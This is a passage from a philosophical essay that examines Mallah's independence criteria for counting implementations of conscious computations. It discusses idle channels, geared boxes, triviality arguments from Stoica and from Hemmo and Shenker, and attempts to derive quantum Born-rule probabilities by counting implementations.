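The ball computer may also need Change in Private, although Mallah introduces that condition only for linear systems. Suppose a tray of spare balls sits beside the machine. One mapping could read channel 2 if it contains balls and channel 1 otherwise, while another does the same with channels 3 and 1. Someone could use the spare balls to start the two mappings in different states, so the mappings pass full independence even if those balls never leave the tray. Change in Private excludes these mappings because channel 2 is empty in the actual run, so channel 1 determines the state.

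The private part can also be a range of values of a single variable, such as the magnitudes that appear on one list but not another. Mallah notes that this would make no sense within one mapping, because a mapping must assign all its substates at once.

### Ways around the condition

The results in the table assume that every mapping uses a plain total and keeps the same code throughout the run. Mallah's rules require neither, and without these assumptions the idle channels can reappear.

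Suppose two channels carry ripples, with channel 1 active and channel 2 at rest. One mapping uses the sum of their states, x₁ + x₂, and another uses the difference, x₁ - x₂. If the system is linear, both mappings follow the rule, and both equal x₁ while channel 2 is at rest. We can also start them in any two states u and v by setting x₁ to (u + v)/2 and x₂ to (u - v)/2. Both mappings use both channels, so neither has a private part and Change in Private doesn't apply. The count is again two, and with suitable weights it is N for N channels. The spinning particle has the same structure, because the mappings that keep its count at two both mix the full component with the empty one.

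This doesn't work for the two-switch boxes, because adding and subtracting give the same result when only odd and even matter. But Mallah also allows mappings that change over time, which is reasonable because a computer might be moving, so its parts would be in different places at different steps. Suppose we read the first switch of an idle box backwards, so that "down" means 1, and read the second switch normally at even-numbered ticks and backwards at odd-numbered ones.

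| Box at tick 0 | Formal state at tick 0 | Box at tick 1 | Formal state at tick 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 10 | 00 | 11 |
| 01 | 11 | 01 | 10 |
| 10 | 00 | 11 | 00 |
| 11 | 01 | 10 | 01 |

Every row follows the rule, and each digit comes from its own switch. Yet the box in the top row never moves and is still read as going through the run 10, 11, 10, 11. If we read every idle box this way, eleven boxes count as eleven implementations even when only one is running. No independence condition could prevent this, because the mappings have nothing in common. The problem is in what counts as an implementation. This counterexample is limited, however, because it relies on the box's linear rule. If a digit flipped only when two others were both 1, as with an AND gate, reading those two backwards would generally break the rule.

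### Repeated cycles and copied answers

The two-switch box goes through 10 and 11 over and over. If the step from 10 to 11 produced an experience, would two cycles produce twice as much of it as one?

Full independence gives a count of one. We can apply one mapping to ticks 0 and 1 and another to ticks 2 and 3, but the state of the box at tick 0 determines its state at tick 2, so the two implementations could not have started in different states. Mallah discusses this problem for a system that goes through states A, B, A and B, and he is unsure what to conclude. The whole sequence is also a run of a longer, three-step computation, which seems to contain two copies of the step from A to B. He says he would expect those copies to count as two but would need another rule to get this result.

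He also considers accepting the count of one, on the grounds that repetition computes nothing new. One advantage is that if every mathematically possible universe existed, simple universes that repeat forever wouldn't dominate the total measure. Another option is to count the cycles separately, but he thinks the measure should then grow linearly with the length of the sequence, not exponentially.

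A count of one is hard to accept for long experiences. In his 1998 message about Bobs and Toms, Mallah gave people more weight if they lived longer. But a sealed simulation that repeated the same painful minute for a year would have no more measure than one that stopped after the first minute. A person who had the same minute of pain on two days would have more, because events in between could have made the second day different. It seems odd that the total pain would depend on whether something could have interrupted it.

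Mallah's other difficult case is a branching system, in which one starting state, A, leads to two later states, B and B′. Both implementations start from A, so they can't start in different states, and if we require full independence, there is only one implementation. Mallah wonders whether the system might have worked out B and B′ separately from the same information, in which case it would be natural to count two. He worries that we may have no way to tell this apart from copying, and that copying an answer or keeping it for longer would then create extra implementations.

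We can often use full independence to make this distinction if we choose the starting point carefully. Suppose a keypad sends a number to two calculators, and each stores the number and works out its square. If we start the mappings when the number is on the keypad, they share a starting state. But if we start them just after both calculators have stored it, one calculator could have held 5 and the other 3, so we count two. If a single calculator sends its answer to two displays, no such starting point exists, because each display receives only the finished answer. The same is true of light that reflects off a ball at the end of a calculation.

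This criterion doesn't help when the two processes never have separate copies of the information they start from. Mallah explored a looser criterion for branching systems, largely because it might help explain quantum probabilities, but for most of the preprint he assumed it was false.

### Two boxes joined by gears

Neither Mallah nor Pruss discusses this case, but the same rules apply to it. Two boxes with two switches each stand side by side, and both start in state 10. Gears connect each switch to its counterpart in the other box, so each pair can only move together. The motors push at the same moment and equally hard, so the gears turn but pass no force between the boxes.

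While the gears are in place, the boxes must be in the same state, so under full independence there is only one implementation. If we remove the gears, each box could be in any state regardless of the other's, and the count rises to two, even though both boxes move exactly as before. If the boxes were conscious, removing the gears would, on this count, double the amount of experience.

A single gear connection is enough to stop two implementations from being independent. Suppose we join only the second switches and start the boxes at 10 and 00. The motor in the first box flips its second switch, and the gears flip the other box's second switch too, although the rule requires that switch to stay still. The mappings have to leave this case out, so the implementations are not independent. The same would be true of two machines with billions of switches each and one connected pair.

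Mallah would probably accept this result, since he wrote in 1998 that computers wired together are not independent implementations, but Pruss would not. He argues that connecting two people's senses or muscles can't change the number of minds if the connection never affects what either of them perceives or does. He also imagines a watcher called Black, who will blow up A and its duplicate A* if he ever sees them differ. They never do, so he never acts. Pruss argues that functionalists must recognise another mind in this case, made up of A, A* and Black. Under full independence, this extra mind doesn't count separately, but the original two may count as one. A mapping for A must leave out the cases in which A* differs from A and Black would destroy them both, so A and A* count as one while Black watches and as two if he falls asleep.

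The best reply is that two boxes joined by gears are one box with thicker parts. If we shortened the connection between two matching switches until they touched, then welded them together, we would have a single switch with a left half and a right half. Almost nobody would count the halves separately. If we did, we would also have to count the halves of every ball, and the Problem of Size would return. The material that holds a ball together makes its halves move together, as the gears do for the boxes, and it too may carry no force between the halves.

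The reply is also consistent with the definition of an implementation, which already depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. Some philosophers reject that requirement, and Mallah defends it in his 2014 paper. Anyone who accepts it can't object to the gears merely because they are idle. Removing the gears has the same effect as adding insulation to Bostrom's copper computer, since both allow the two halves to behave differently.

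In the online discussion *Double-thick transistors and other subjective phenomena*, one participant suggests that merging two computers into a double computer changes the odds in a betting problem because the double computer gets only one bet, while the separate computers had two. The linked boxes could likewise place only one bet between them, whereas separate boxes could place different bets, even if they never did.

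The reply works less well for Black, because two people and an armed observer don't look like one person with thicker parts. But Black can't react instantly, and Mallah allows a computer's counterfactual behaviour to go wrong after the steps that a mapping covers. If Black needs a second to react, A and A* could start in different states and both follow the rule for that second, so any experience shorter than a second would still count twice. The gears act immediately, so there is no such interval.

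Full independence also answers Pruss's question about which cut turns the electronic mind with paired red and blue circuits into two minds. It is the last cut, because as long as any internal joint remains, the red and blue wires that meet there must carry the same signal, so the circuits can't be in every combination of states. Pruss leaves the connections to the outside world in place, so we would have to exclude shared inputs and outputs from the test, or even the last cut would not be enough. This answer isn't arbitrary, but it gives the last joint a unique importance, although all the joints are physically alike. Bostrom's fractional numbers of experiences for partly parallel systems might allow a more gradual change from one mind to two.

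## Which triviality arguments do the criteria leave standing?

Full independence compares whole implementations and ignores the structure of the physical states behind them. Using it within a single mapping would let in false implementations such as the eight-position dial. Mallah therefore uses substate independence and the other conditions for an implementation to decide which mappings are valid, and then uses full independence to decide how many of the valid ones to count.

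Without the first level, an observer could predict nothing from the count. A dial with 4^10 positions, a little over a million, can store ten base-4 digits, and each digit can give the starting state of a different copy of the two-switch computation. With a clock beside it to supply the later states, the dial would count as ten implementations of that computation and ten of every other computation with four states, so all of them would have the same measure.

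The second level can't correct mistakes made at the first. If a false implementation meets the substate independence criterion, it adds to the measure of some experience. The count therefore depends on how well the first level withstands the remaining triviality arguments.

### The choice of physical description

The rules of substate independence restrict what the physical variables may reveal, so applying them requires a list of those variables. The obvious variables for the two-switch box are the positions of the two switches, but we could describe the box just as completely by the position of the first switch and whether the two switches differ. The motor changes whether they differ when, and only when, the first switch is up, so these variables follow the same rule as the original ones.

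| Switches | Digits from the two switches | Digits from the first switch and whether they differ |
|---|---|---|
| Up, down | 10 | 11 |
| Up, up | 11 | 10 |
| Down, down | 00 | 00 |
| Down, up | 01 | 01 |

If the switch positions are the basic variables, only the first set of digits is valid. The second set is invalid because we have to look at both switches to find out whether they differ, and this also reveals the other digit in that set. If the basic variables are the first switch and the difference, only the second set is valid. The choice of basic variables determines whether a box that starts with its switches up and down performs the run 10, 11, 10, 11 or the run 11, 10, 11, 10.

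Mallah accepts that each system must have one true description. In classical mechanics he uses the positions and velocities of the particles, and in quantum mechanics the wavefunction in the *position basis*, which assigns a number to every possible arrangement of the particles in space. Physicists can also describe the wavefunction in terms of energy, but then each component just oscillates at its own rate, and we can label states with the same energy however we like. Two very different machines with the same list of energies would look alike in this description, so we could learn little from it about what either one computes.

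In partial defence of this choice, Mallah argues that the idea of a brain state already implies some preferred description. One could add that forces depend on distance, which gives position a special role in the laws of physics. But he concedes that energy states are special in their own way. Relativity causes another difficulty, because the description depends on the observer's motion. He suggests that there may be one real frame of reference, or that the number of implementations may be the same in every frame, which he thinks likely but doesn't prove.

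Other choices are less troublesome. *Are algorithms always arbitrary?* (Percy 2024) lists three that anyone must make to find an algorithm in a physical system: where the system ends and its environment begins, which features are the inputs and outputs, and what their states mean. In one of Percy's examples, a blind user types a question into a laptop, and a robot reads the screen, does some further calculation, and speaks the answer. We could say that the algorithm ends at the screen or at the robot's voice, and physics gives no reason to prefer either.

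Mallah doesn't need to choose between them, because the equipment carries out both computations and he considers all valid mappings. But he can't also accept every basic description. If he did, we could relabel a chain of cells as a grid with many dimensions, and a clock would again compute everything.

Percy argues that existing computational theories of consciousness have difficulty fully maintaining three attractive claims together: that algorithms have effects, that any suitable material can run them, and that only a modest number of things are conscious. Mallah's privileged description preserves the third claim but somewhat weakens the second. A machine can still be made of anything, but its basic variables must have the right structure. Percy leaves the question open because he thinks some complex algorithms might avoid the problem.

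The exceptions to the rules are another possible weakness. Besides the exceptions for small physical differences, inherited labels and transferred labels, Mallah allows a mapping to turn one whole-number variable into a row of bits, where the bit at the variable's current value is 1 and the rest are 0. We may then treat the bits as independent, although only one can be 1 at a time. This turns a clock into a chain of cells, and only the ban on relabelling prevents the chain from becoming a grid. Mallah also has to forbid making a second row from the same values, since otherwise one variable could supply any number of bits. So some exceptions are safe only because of other restrictions, and he checks them by looking for bad examples but has not proved that none exist.

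### Transitions that never happen

Substate independence also needs the requirement about counterfactual transitions. Without that requirement, as Mallah points out, any set of inert bits could be the output of any computation. Some philosophers find it incredible that steps a system never takes could affect what it experiences. In *Does a computer think if no one is around to see it?*, Stoica (2023) asks whether the system would need to be able to know its alternative histories.

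Mallah discusses an example from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who imagined a computer that works normally for the one input it actually receives. For any other input, it would need separate machinery that stays idle during the run. Disconnecting this machinery doesn't change what the active part does, so Maudlin holds that if the run was conscious before, it should still be conscious. But the computer no longer makes the right transitions for other inputs.

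Mallah first replies with an opposing intuition. If-then relationships and feedback seem important to consciousness, and they can depend on parts that happen to be idle. An idle part still obeys the laws of motion, even when the forces on it cancel to zero. He compares a tangled heap of wired switches with a set of switches that flip at random and happen to match it for a while. The wired switches affect each other in a definite pattern that we could trace through the wires. The random switches have no such pattern, so it would be strange to say that they perform the same computation.

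His second reply is that the disconnected computer still implements a closely related computation. We can leave the missing machinery out of the mapping and treat the signals it would have sent as inputs, or we can add a "halt" state for the cases where the computer would get stuck. For the input that actually arrives, the related computation may give rise to the same experience as the original.

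The same reply deals with a computer in a "straitjacket", where an external monitor would correct any departure from a fixed sequence. The computer never departs from the sequence, so the monitor never intervenes. Mallah excludes the monitor from the mapping and treats its corrections as inputs that happen to change nothing.

This also improves the result in Pruss's example, where Black watches A and its duplicate A* and would blow them up if he ever saw them differ. If the mappings must leave out every case in which Black would act, A and A* count as one mind while he is awake. If we instead treat his bomb as an input that never arrives, the mappings can include cases where A and A* differ, so A and A* count as two minds whether or not he is watching. The two boxes with every switch geared to its counterpart still count as one, because the gears prevent them from even starting in different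 states.

It is hard to say how close is close enough, and Mallah gives no general definition, but his verdicts on two examples seem reasonable. He rejects as too distant a case in which a row of switches already shows the correct answer to a hard problem by coincidence. A man called Bob would come and calculate the answer if the problem were any different, but he never comes. Any switches anywhere could show that answer, even though we could describe this case, like Maudlin's, as a computation that works for one input and needs help with the rest. Mallah also excludes a machine that replays a recording of the right activity without checking at each step whether something has gone wrong.

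Closely related computations also create a new counting problem, which Mallah doesn't discuss. Suppose an intact computer has ten idle components, and a mapping can exclude any of them and treat their signals as inputs. There are 2^10 = 1,024 ways to do this, each giving a slightly different computation. If all of them produce the same experience and we count them separately, that experience has a measure of 1,024, so the Problem of Size recurs.

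The 2007 definition of full independence can't remove any of the 1,024, because it only compares implementations of the same computation. Mallah might appeal to his rule against counting a computation that is conscious only because it simulates another. This would work if a single smallest computation were responsible for the experience, but there may not be one. *Independence Criteria for Implementations* is worded more broadly and has us maximise the number of simultaneous independent implementations "for all conscious computations". If this means one set that covers every conscious computation, at most one of the 1,024 could be included.

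### Replacing or removing a brain

Mallah attributes a different argument against counterfactual transitions to Mark Bishop. Suppose we replace the parts of a conscious brain one at a time with devices that produce a fixed series of outputs. By luck or careful prediction, these match what the original parts would have produced. The rest of the brain still receives the same signals, so the person can't notice or report any change. If consciousness neither fades unnoticed nor suddenly vanishes, the final collection of devices must be as conscious as the original brain, even though it would have responded wrongly to any other signals.

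Bishop argues against computationalism using the same kind of replacement that Chalmers had used in a familiar argument for it. In Chalmers's version, the new parts worked properly in all circumstances.

Mallah rejects the assumption that experience can't change without the person noticing. In his *partial-brain argument*, we gradually remove parts of the brain without replacing them, but supply the rest with the signals it would have received from them. Eventually only a few cells are left, and then none, so the experience can't stay the same throughout. If it doesn't vanish suddenly, it becomes more and more partial. The person could never make a mental note of this, because the remaining cells do exactly what they would have done anyway.

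Suppose we fill the gaps with something inert that supplies the same signals. The remaining brain is unchanged, so it can have the same partial consciousness. Bishop's fixed-output devices might be inert in this way. Mallah adds that people are poor judges of their own experience even in ordinary life, since few notice how little detail they see at the edges of their vision.

The partial-brain argument shows that a computationalist can consistently deny that Bishop's final collection of devices is conscious, but not that the denial is correct. Mallah acknowledges that the argument also has a drawback. If experience can fade without anyone noticing, Chalmers's thought experiment of replacing neurons with working chips no longer shows that the chips would be conscious.

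### Different computations in one machine

Even if we accept all of Mallah's conditions, one machine can carry out different computations at the same time. Suppose a gate has two inputs and one output, each of which can be low, middle or high. The output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. The gate computes AND if only "high" counts as 1, and OR if "middle" counts as 1 too.

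| Inputs | Output | Only high is 1 | Middle and high are 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, high | High | 1 and 1 give 1 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| High, middle | Middle | 1 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| High, low | Middle | 1 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 0 give 1 |
| Middle, middle | Middle | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 1 give 1 |
| Middle, low | Middle | 0 and 0 give 0 | 1 and 0 give 1 |
| Low, low | Low | 0 and 0 give 0 | 0 and 0 give 0 |

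The gate is an AND gate under the first mapping, where the output is 1 only if both inputs are 1, and an OR gate under the second, where the output is 1 if either input is. Both mappings give the right result in every case, and each digit comes from its own part of the gate. We can tell from a low output that both inputs were low, which would normally break the rule about earlier substates. But the exception for small physical differences lets us treat low and middle as a single range in the first mapping, and middle and high as one in the second.

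Hemmo and Shenker call the general result the *multiple-computations theorem*. In its modest form, the theorem is that some systems complex enough to compute carry out more than one computation during the same physical process. They regard this as uncontroversial and hold that it remains true under all the usual restrictions on mappings. If a brain is one of these systems, and a mind is a computation it carries out, the brain might have several whole minds. They call this the many-minds problem and distinguish it from the harmless case in which different parts of a brain do different things.

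One proposed solution is that a system's surroundings select the right computation. On this view, a laptop is running a word processor because its screen affects a person's eyes in a certain way. Hemmo and Shenker object that the surroundings interact with the laptop in several ways at once. Electromagnetic interactions depend on one set of the laptop's properties and gravitational interactions on another. To explain why the first set matters, we would have to explain why certain properties of the person matter more than others, and adding a second observer raises the same question.

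Specifying inputs and outputs could stop the regress, but Putnam had already argued that this leads to behaviourism. Suppose a device receives a string of six 1s at 12:00 and prints two 1s at 12:07. If mappings are unrestricted, we can map its intermediate states to the steps of any program that gives this result, so only its behaviour matters. Mallah's rules do better because they also require the intermediate steps to have suitable physical variables and the right counterfactual transitions.

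Hemmo and Shenker's own solution is to identify each type of mental state with a particular physical property of the brain. The other properties are equally real, but they are not experiences. This selects one computation, though it no longer matters much that it is a computation. On this view, a machine without the right property can't have the same mental states, whatever program it runs. Someone who accepts the view would count occurrences of the property instead of implementations.

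Mallah has less need to single out one computation, since he expects a system to implement many. If a brain carries out more than one computation, it doesn't follow that more than one of them is a mind. A single gate is easy to read in two ways, but a second mind would require a consistent second reading of billions of components, and the resulting computation would have to be of a conscious type.

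If a brain did have a second conscious reading, though, requiring independence wouldn't settle how to count it. If we compare only implementations of the same computation, as in the 2007 definition, each reading has a measure of one, and the brain has two minds. If we compare all conscious computations together, the two readings may fail to be independent, as they do for the gate, where an input can't be 1 under the first mapping and 0 under the second. In that case, only one reading can belong to the largest independent set, but the set is equally large with either, so the rule doesn't determine which experience exists.

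Hemmo and Shenker say that, empirically, we seem to have a single whole mind. This is weak evidence against a second mind in the same brain, because each mind would presumably seem to itself to be the only one.

### Every answer from one calculation

Stoica argues for a much larger number of minds. He considers a computer that keeps its input in memory and has a clock that never repeats a reading, so two runs with different inputs can never reach the same state. With n bits of input there are 2^n separate histories, and we can swap their labels without changing the rule that takes each state to the next. Stoica concludes that a computer working on one input also works on all the others, in encoded form. The counterfactual transitions are also correct, because the swap relabels every history at once.

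Stoica's main example is a program for dividing coins fairly between two friends. They have three 5-cent coins, two 10-cent coins and a 25-cent coin, 60 cents in all. For each division, the program calculates the difference between the friends' shares and records who gets each coin. Stoica runs it on the division that gives one friend everything, where the difference is 60 cents. He then decodes this result to obtain the answers for all 64 possible divisions, including a fair one in which the first friend gets the 25-cent coin and one 5-cent coin, and the second gets the rest.

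To decode the result as this fair division, we relabel the records of the four coins that go to the second friend. Those coins are worth 30 cents, and moving them changes the difference by twice that, so we also subtract 60 from the stored difference. This gives the correct answer, zero, but the decoding has done the arithmetic that makes the division fair.

The decoding also violates substate independence. The amount we subtract depends on the coin records, so the mapping must use the records of all four coins to find the decoded difference. Each of those records is a separate substate of the same decoded state, so the variables used to find the difference reveal other current substates, and the mapping is invalid. Stoica anticipates the objection that the decoding merely undoes the calculation and repeats it for another input, and replies that he applies the transformation in a single step.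 But that doesn't make the mapping valid, because Mallah's rule depends on which variables the mapping uses.

Simpler reinterpretations do satisfy the criteria. Stoica describes a gate that gives a different output for just one of its four combinations of inputs. There are eight ways to label its two inputs and its output with 0s and 1s, and each makes the gate compute a different logical function. Each digit still depends on its own variable, so Mallah's rules allow all eight. If experience depends on the structure of a computation and not on the names of its states, consistently swapping the names throughout a machine shouldn't create a new mind.

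Stoica rejects restrictions based on structure for a different reason. He argues that computer science doesn't require a machine's internal structure to match the data it processes. One universal machine has only two tape symbols and 18 internal states, yet it can simulate machines with far more of both. It couldn't do so if every part of a simulated machine had to match a part of the real one.

Mallah's rules allow a substate of the simulated machine to depend on several cells of the tape, as long as those cells don't reveal the other substates. Transferred labels also let a single row of memory represent a grid. Encryption is a harder case. Stoica mentions methods that let a server process encrypted data without decrypting it, so that only the customer can read the result. If the encrypted form of a digit contained traces of the earlier digits that produced it, the server might fail Mallah's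 rules, even though the customer always received the right answer and an engineer would say that the server had run the program.

This dispute is partly about words. Stoica allows that minds may depend on structure, but says such a theory would concern "structure-dependent computations" rather than computation as computer science understands it. Mallah could accept that label without changing his theory.

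Stoica also uses his decodings to argue that human minds are not computations at all. If a brain supported every decodable mind, most of those minds would have wildly inconsistent beliefs, even among minds that remembered reading his article. Someone who finds that their own beliefs are reasonably consistent therefore has evidence against the theory. Let H be the hypothesis that minds are computations and C the observation of consistency. Bayes' theorem gives:

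P(H|C) = P(C|H)P(H) / [P(C|H)P(H) + P(C|not H)P(not H)]

Stoica sets P(C|not H) to 1 and takes P(C|H) to be extremely small. If P(C|H) were one in a million, someone who started out equally confident in H and not H would end up giving H a probability of about one in a million.

Stoica's result depends on counting every decoding equally. If substate independence excludes nearly all of them, P(C|H) need not be small, and the observation may barely change the probability of H. Mallah uses similar evidence when he argues that human observations count against a measure that grows steeply with brain size. Both think that counting every mapping would make ordinary observers absurdly rare, but Stoica concludes that minds are not computations, while Mallah concludes that we should not count every mapping.

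### Other restrictions on mappings

Many philosophers have proposed their own restrictions. Hemmo and Shenker list accounts that require a certain causal structure, certain dispositions, the right kind of mechanism, or correct behaviour in other possible circumstances. They also mention Frances Egan's pragmatic constraints. They describe all of these as conditions for a system to implement a computation, so these restrictions serve the same purpose as Mallah's first level. Such a condition can reduce the number of valid mappings, but it doesn't determine whether two mappings that satisfy it count as one implementation or two.

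The box with three switch magnitudes has four mappings, which recognise different lists of magnitudes. All four describe real causes and are correct about what would happen in other circumstances, so causal and modal conditions don't remove the extra mappings.

An account based on usefulness or purpose might remove the remaining triviality arguments. For example, if the box's designer cared only about the signs of the switches, we could say that the mapping that recognises every magnitude is the real one. But Percy points out that a computational theory of consciousness can't rely on an outside observer, because another person's purposes could then determine whether someone was conscious. And if the observer's mind gave the computation its meaning, we would be using a mind to explain what a mind is.

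Percy mentions a 2018 work by the philosopher Mark Sprevak in connection with two related ideas, extensional adequacy and pluralism. *Extensional adequacy* here means that a theory should attribute consciousness to a modest range of physical systems and not to nearly everything. A theory could meet this requirement and still count one brain many times over. Pluralism holds that different scientific purposes may call for different accounts of computation. Percy thinks pluralism works where scientists study a system from outside, but not for an experience that is supposed to exist regardless of anyone's purposes.

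In *System, Subsystem, Hive*, Fekete, van Leeuwen and Edelman (2016) ask for a graded measure of consciousness, because they regard consciousness as a matter of degree. They want it to allow comparisons between systems, and between different times in the life of one system. Their measure concerns how conscious a system is, whereas Mallah's concerns how much of a given type of experience there is. Two identical brains could each have the same degree of consciousness as one brain alone, and we would still have to decide whether there were two experiences. Fekete and colleagues also face what they call the *boundary problem*: a poorly constrained measure can attribute consciousness to the wrong systems, such as parts of a conscious system or groups of conscious systems.

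## Can an independence criterion reproduce quantum probabilities?

Quantum mechanics is the only real test of a rule for counting implementations, and it is a test only under the many-worlds interpretation, where each result of a measurement occurs in its own *branch* of the wavefunction.

Suppose a physicist repeatedly prepares electrons so that the squared amplitude is 0.9 for spin up and 0.1 for spin down. By the Born rule, she should see "up" about 90 times in 100 trials. But every trial has a branch for each result, so if the two branches always had equal measure, nearly all observers would see "up" about 50 times. Fewer than one in a billion would see it at least 80 times. Experiments agree with the Born rule, so a criterion that gives the branches equal measure conflicts with the evidence.

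In *Decision Theory is a Red Herring for the Many Worlds Interpretation* (2008), Mallah writes that many-worlds "stands or falls" on whether proper counting gives the Born rule. A failure wouldn't show whether the fault lay in the counting rule, computationalism, or the claim that the wavefunction is all there is. In *Everettian Interpretations of Quantum Mechanics*, Blackshaw and Franklin (2026) note that the modern version of many-worlds already relies on a functionalist view of what exists, which remains controversial among philosophers.

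### Why the rule can't just be added

We could avoid the test by adding the Born rule to the theory as an extra law. Mallah objects that the wavefunction and the theory of mind may already imply a different rule, which the Born rule would then contradict. The new law would also govern conscious observations without affecting anything physical, which looks like dualism, and it would spoil the simplicity that makes many-worlds attractive.

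The physicist David Deutsch and the philosopher David Wallace try to derive the rule without counting anything. They argue that a rational person who cares about what happens in future branches must weight them by squared amplitude. Mallah replies with a deliberately silly alternative from the philosopher David Albert, in which a branch's probability is its squared amplitude multiplied by the observer's body mass. Wallace considers it irrational to follow this rule, because people would want their future selves to gain weight in good branches and lose it in bad ones. Mallah answers that this would be sensible if heavier people had more consciousness. Rationality can't tell us how much consciousness each branch contains, only how to act once we know the amount.

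The rule that needs explaining differs slightly from the textbook one, because the measure of a branch should be its squared amplitude multiplied by the number of people alive in it. For example, if one result of an experiment triggers a bomb that kills everyone nearby, there will be few observers of that result afterwards, whatever its amplitude.

Counting is harder for quantum systems than for classical machines. A classical machine should count once whether its switches have magnitude 2 or 50, but a quantum branch with three times the amplitude of another should count nine times as much. Amplitude is also a kind of magnitude, so a criterion that excludes the magnitude of switches from the count will tend to exclude amplitude too.

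### Measure can't double at every branching

The count must also stay roughly constant over time. If an observer's measure doubled whenever the world branched, even one branching a day would multiply it over ten years by a factor with about 1,100 digits. Writing in 2007, Mallah observed that a similar person in 2017 would then have so much more measure that his chance of finding himself in 2007 would be negligible. Since he was in 2007, he rejected the doubling hypothesis.

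A reader in 2017 could have made the same argument about 2027. On this hypothesis, almost all observers live very near the end of the period in which observers exist, so anyone who expects life to continue for another week has evidence against it. But the argument works only against steep growth. If measure doubled once in ten years, it would not be surprising to find oneself in the earlier year.

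Squared amplitude meets this requirement automatically. When a branch splits, the squared amplitudes of the new branches add up to that of the old one, so a measure proportional to squared amplitude stays the same unless people are born or die.

### What the two main criteria give

In a quantum system, the variables relevant to the substate-style criterion are the values of the wavefunction at different points of *configuration space*, the space of all possible arrangements of the particles. We can divide the part of this space that a branch occupies into small regions and base a separate mapping on each. The regions can't be too small, because waves spread out and interfere with neighbouring waves, but within that limit each region gives another implementation.

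The count therefore depends on the branch's volume. If we triple the wavefunction throughout a branch, every part of it still changes in the same way, and we get no new regions. The physicist's "up" and "down" branches differ mainly in the position of a pointer and the state of her brain, so they should have similar volumes and therefore similar measures, but her experiment rules this out.

Under full independence, which requires that implementations could have started in different states, we count *orthogonal components* instead. We can picture the wavefunction as an arrow in a space with many dimensions, and its orthogonal components as pieces of the arrow at right angles to each other. Each component can support a separate implementation because we could have changed it without changing the rest.

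If a finite region allows only a finite number of such components, as the theory of black holes suggests, their number again doesn't depend on amplitude. If there are infinitely many, we can't compare their numbers in two branches until we choose how to take the limit.

Mallah suggests a way of counting that would reproduce quantum probabilities in his *Equal Norm Regularization Conjecture*. We cut each branch into orthogonal pieces of the same length, ε, and let ε shrink towards zero. By Pythagoras' theorem, k of these pieces add up to a vector with squared length kε², so a branch with amplitude a has about |a|²/ε² pieces. Suppose the "up" branch has a squared amplitude of 0.9 and the "down" branch 0.1. If ε² is 0.001, they have 900 and 100 pieces. If ε² is a hundred times smaller, they have 90,000 and 10,000, so the ratio remains nine to one, as the Born rule requires.

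But we could also cut both branches into the same number of pieces, with longer pieces in the "up" branch, and let that number grow. The ratio would stay one to one. Full independence doesn't favour either procedure, so all the agreement with the Born rule comes from the decision to make the pieces equally long. One could object that Mallah chose the conjecture because it yields the Born rule, and he concedes that this objection "is not without merit". He claims only that computationalism *could* imply the Born rule and need not imply a wrong one.

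### Several endings from one beginning

MCII #3 is the looser criterion that Mallah explored for branching systems in 2007. It applies the substate-style test only to the starting state of a step. Two mappings can share that state and still count separately if they rely on different ranges of physical values at the end of the step.

The value of a wavefunction at each point is a complex number, which we can draw on a plane. The number's distance from the centre is its amplitude. Mallah conjectures that if a computation starts in a given state, the values at the end of the step are certain to cover some area of this plane. We can then place a fine, even grid on the plane and let each grid point in that area provide another mapping. A wave that covers a disc with three times the radius of another's covers nine times as many grid points, so the number of mappings is proportional to squared amplitude.

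This result depends heavily on the even grid. If we spaced the points evenly by distance and angle instead, a disc with three times the radius would contain only three times as many points. Mallah considers an even grid natural, but he finds it strange that one beginning could give several independent implementations.

### Competing with noise

Mallah's remaining proposal keeps the stricter criteria and lets amplitude affect the number of implementations indirectly. A region can support an implementation only if the wave in it stands out clearly enough from the background. If configuration space is full of faint, random waves, a strong wave can stand out in a smaller region than a weak one can, which leaves room for more implementations.

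Suppose a wave has amplitude A and a mapping takes its digits from a region of volume V. The contributions from different parts of the region reinforce each other, so the signal is proportional to AV. The noise has a typical strength n, but its contributions are as likely to cancel as to reinforce each other, so the total grows only with the square root of the volume, as n√V. The ratio of signal to noise is therefore

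AV / (n√V) = A√V / n.

If the computation needs this ratio to be at least R, the smallest region that will work has volume

V = R²n² / A².

The number of regions that fit into a given total volume is then proportional to A²/n². If the noise is the same everywhere, this gives the Born rule.

The following table uses a required ratio of 10 and a total volume of 900, in arbitrary units.

| Amplitude | Noise | Smallest working region | Implementations |
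|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 25 | 36 |
| 3 | 1 | 11.1 | 81 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 25 | 36 |

This count also stays constant over time. If the branch with amplitude 2 splits into two branches, each with half its squared amplitude and the same volume available as before, each has 18 implementations, and the total is still 36.

In a space with very many dimensions, almost all of a wave's volume is near its edge, where the wave is weak and even such faint noise can matter. In a ball with 1,000 dimensions, for example, the outermost one percent of the radius contains more than 99.99 percent of the volume.

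The Problem of Size may also arise here in a different form. A computer with an unused memory bit works whether the bit is 0 or 1, so it seems to work in twice the volume of configuration space. If seeing "up" made a person use slightly more memory than seeing "down", the probabilities would be wrong. Mallah replies that if the unused bit has almost no amplitude for being flipped, noise overwhelms the wave in the extra volume. If it has a substantial amplitude for being flipped, the unflipped state has correspondingly less. In both cases the total should follow squared amplitude.

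### The Rocket Problem

The most obvious source of the noise is the other branches, whose waves never fall quite to zero. Hanson (2003), in *When Worlds Collide*, had already tried to derive the Born rule by counting worlds, without any new physics. In his theory, large worlds disrupt or "mangle" those with much smaller amplitudes, and only the surviving worlds are counted. Mallah doubts that the disruption is strong enough, since it would require something like a dead cat turning into a living one by quantum tunnelling. His own version needs the noise to matter only at the edges of a branch.

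But noise from other branches would vary across configuration space. Suppose a team launches a rocket if an electron's spin is up and does nothing if it is down. Few other branches contain a rocket in that position, so the "up" branch is in a less noisy region. If both results have an amplitude of 1 but the noise is half as strong in the "up" branch, the table gives 36 implementations for "up" and 9 for "down". The planned launch would therefore make observers see "up" 80 percent of the time, although the Born rule gives 50 percent.

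Mallah calls this the *Rocket Problem*. He notes that laboratory tests of the Born rule rarely have such dramatic consequences, so experiments may not have ruled out the effect. He still tentatively concludes that the method fails with this source of noise. It would be very odd if people could make a result more common by planning to do something unusual when they saw it.

A uniform source would solve the problem. Mallah considers radiation caused by the expansion of the universe, which would be uniform enough but probably much weaker than the noise from other branches. He also considers faint waves left over from the beginning of the universe, which could be strong and uniform enough, but nobody knows whether they exist.

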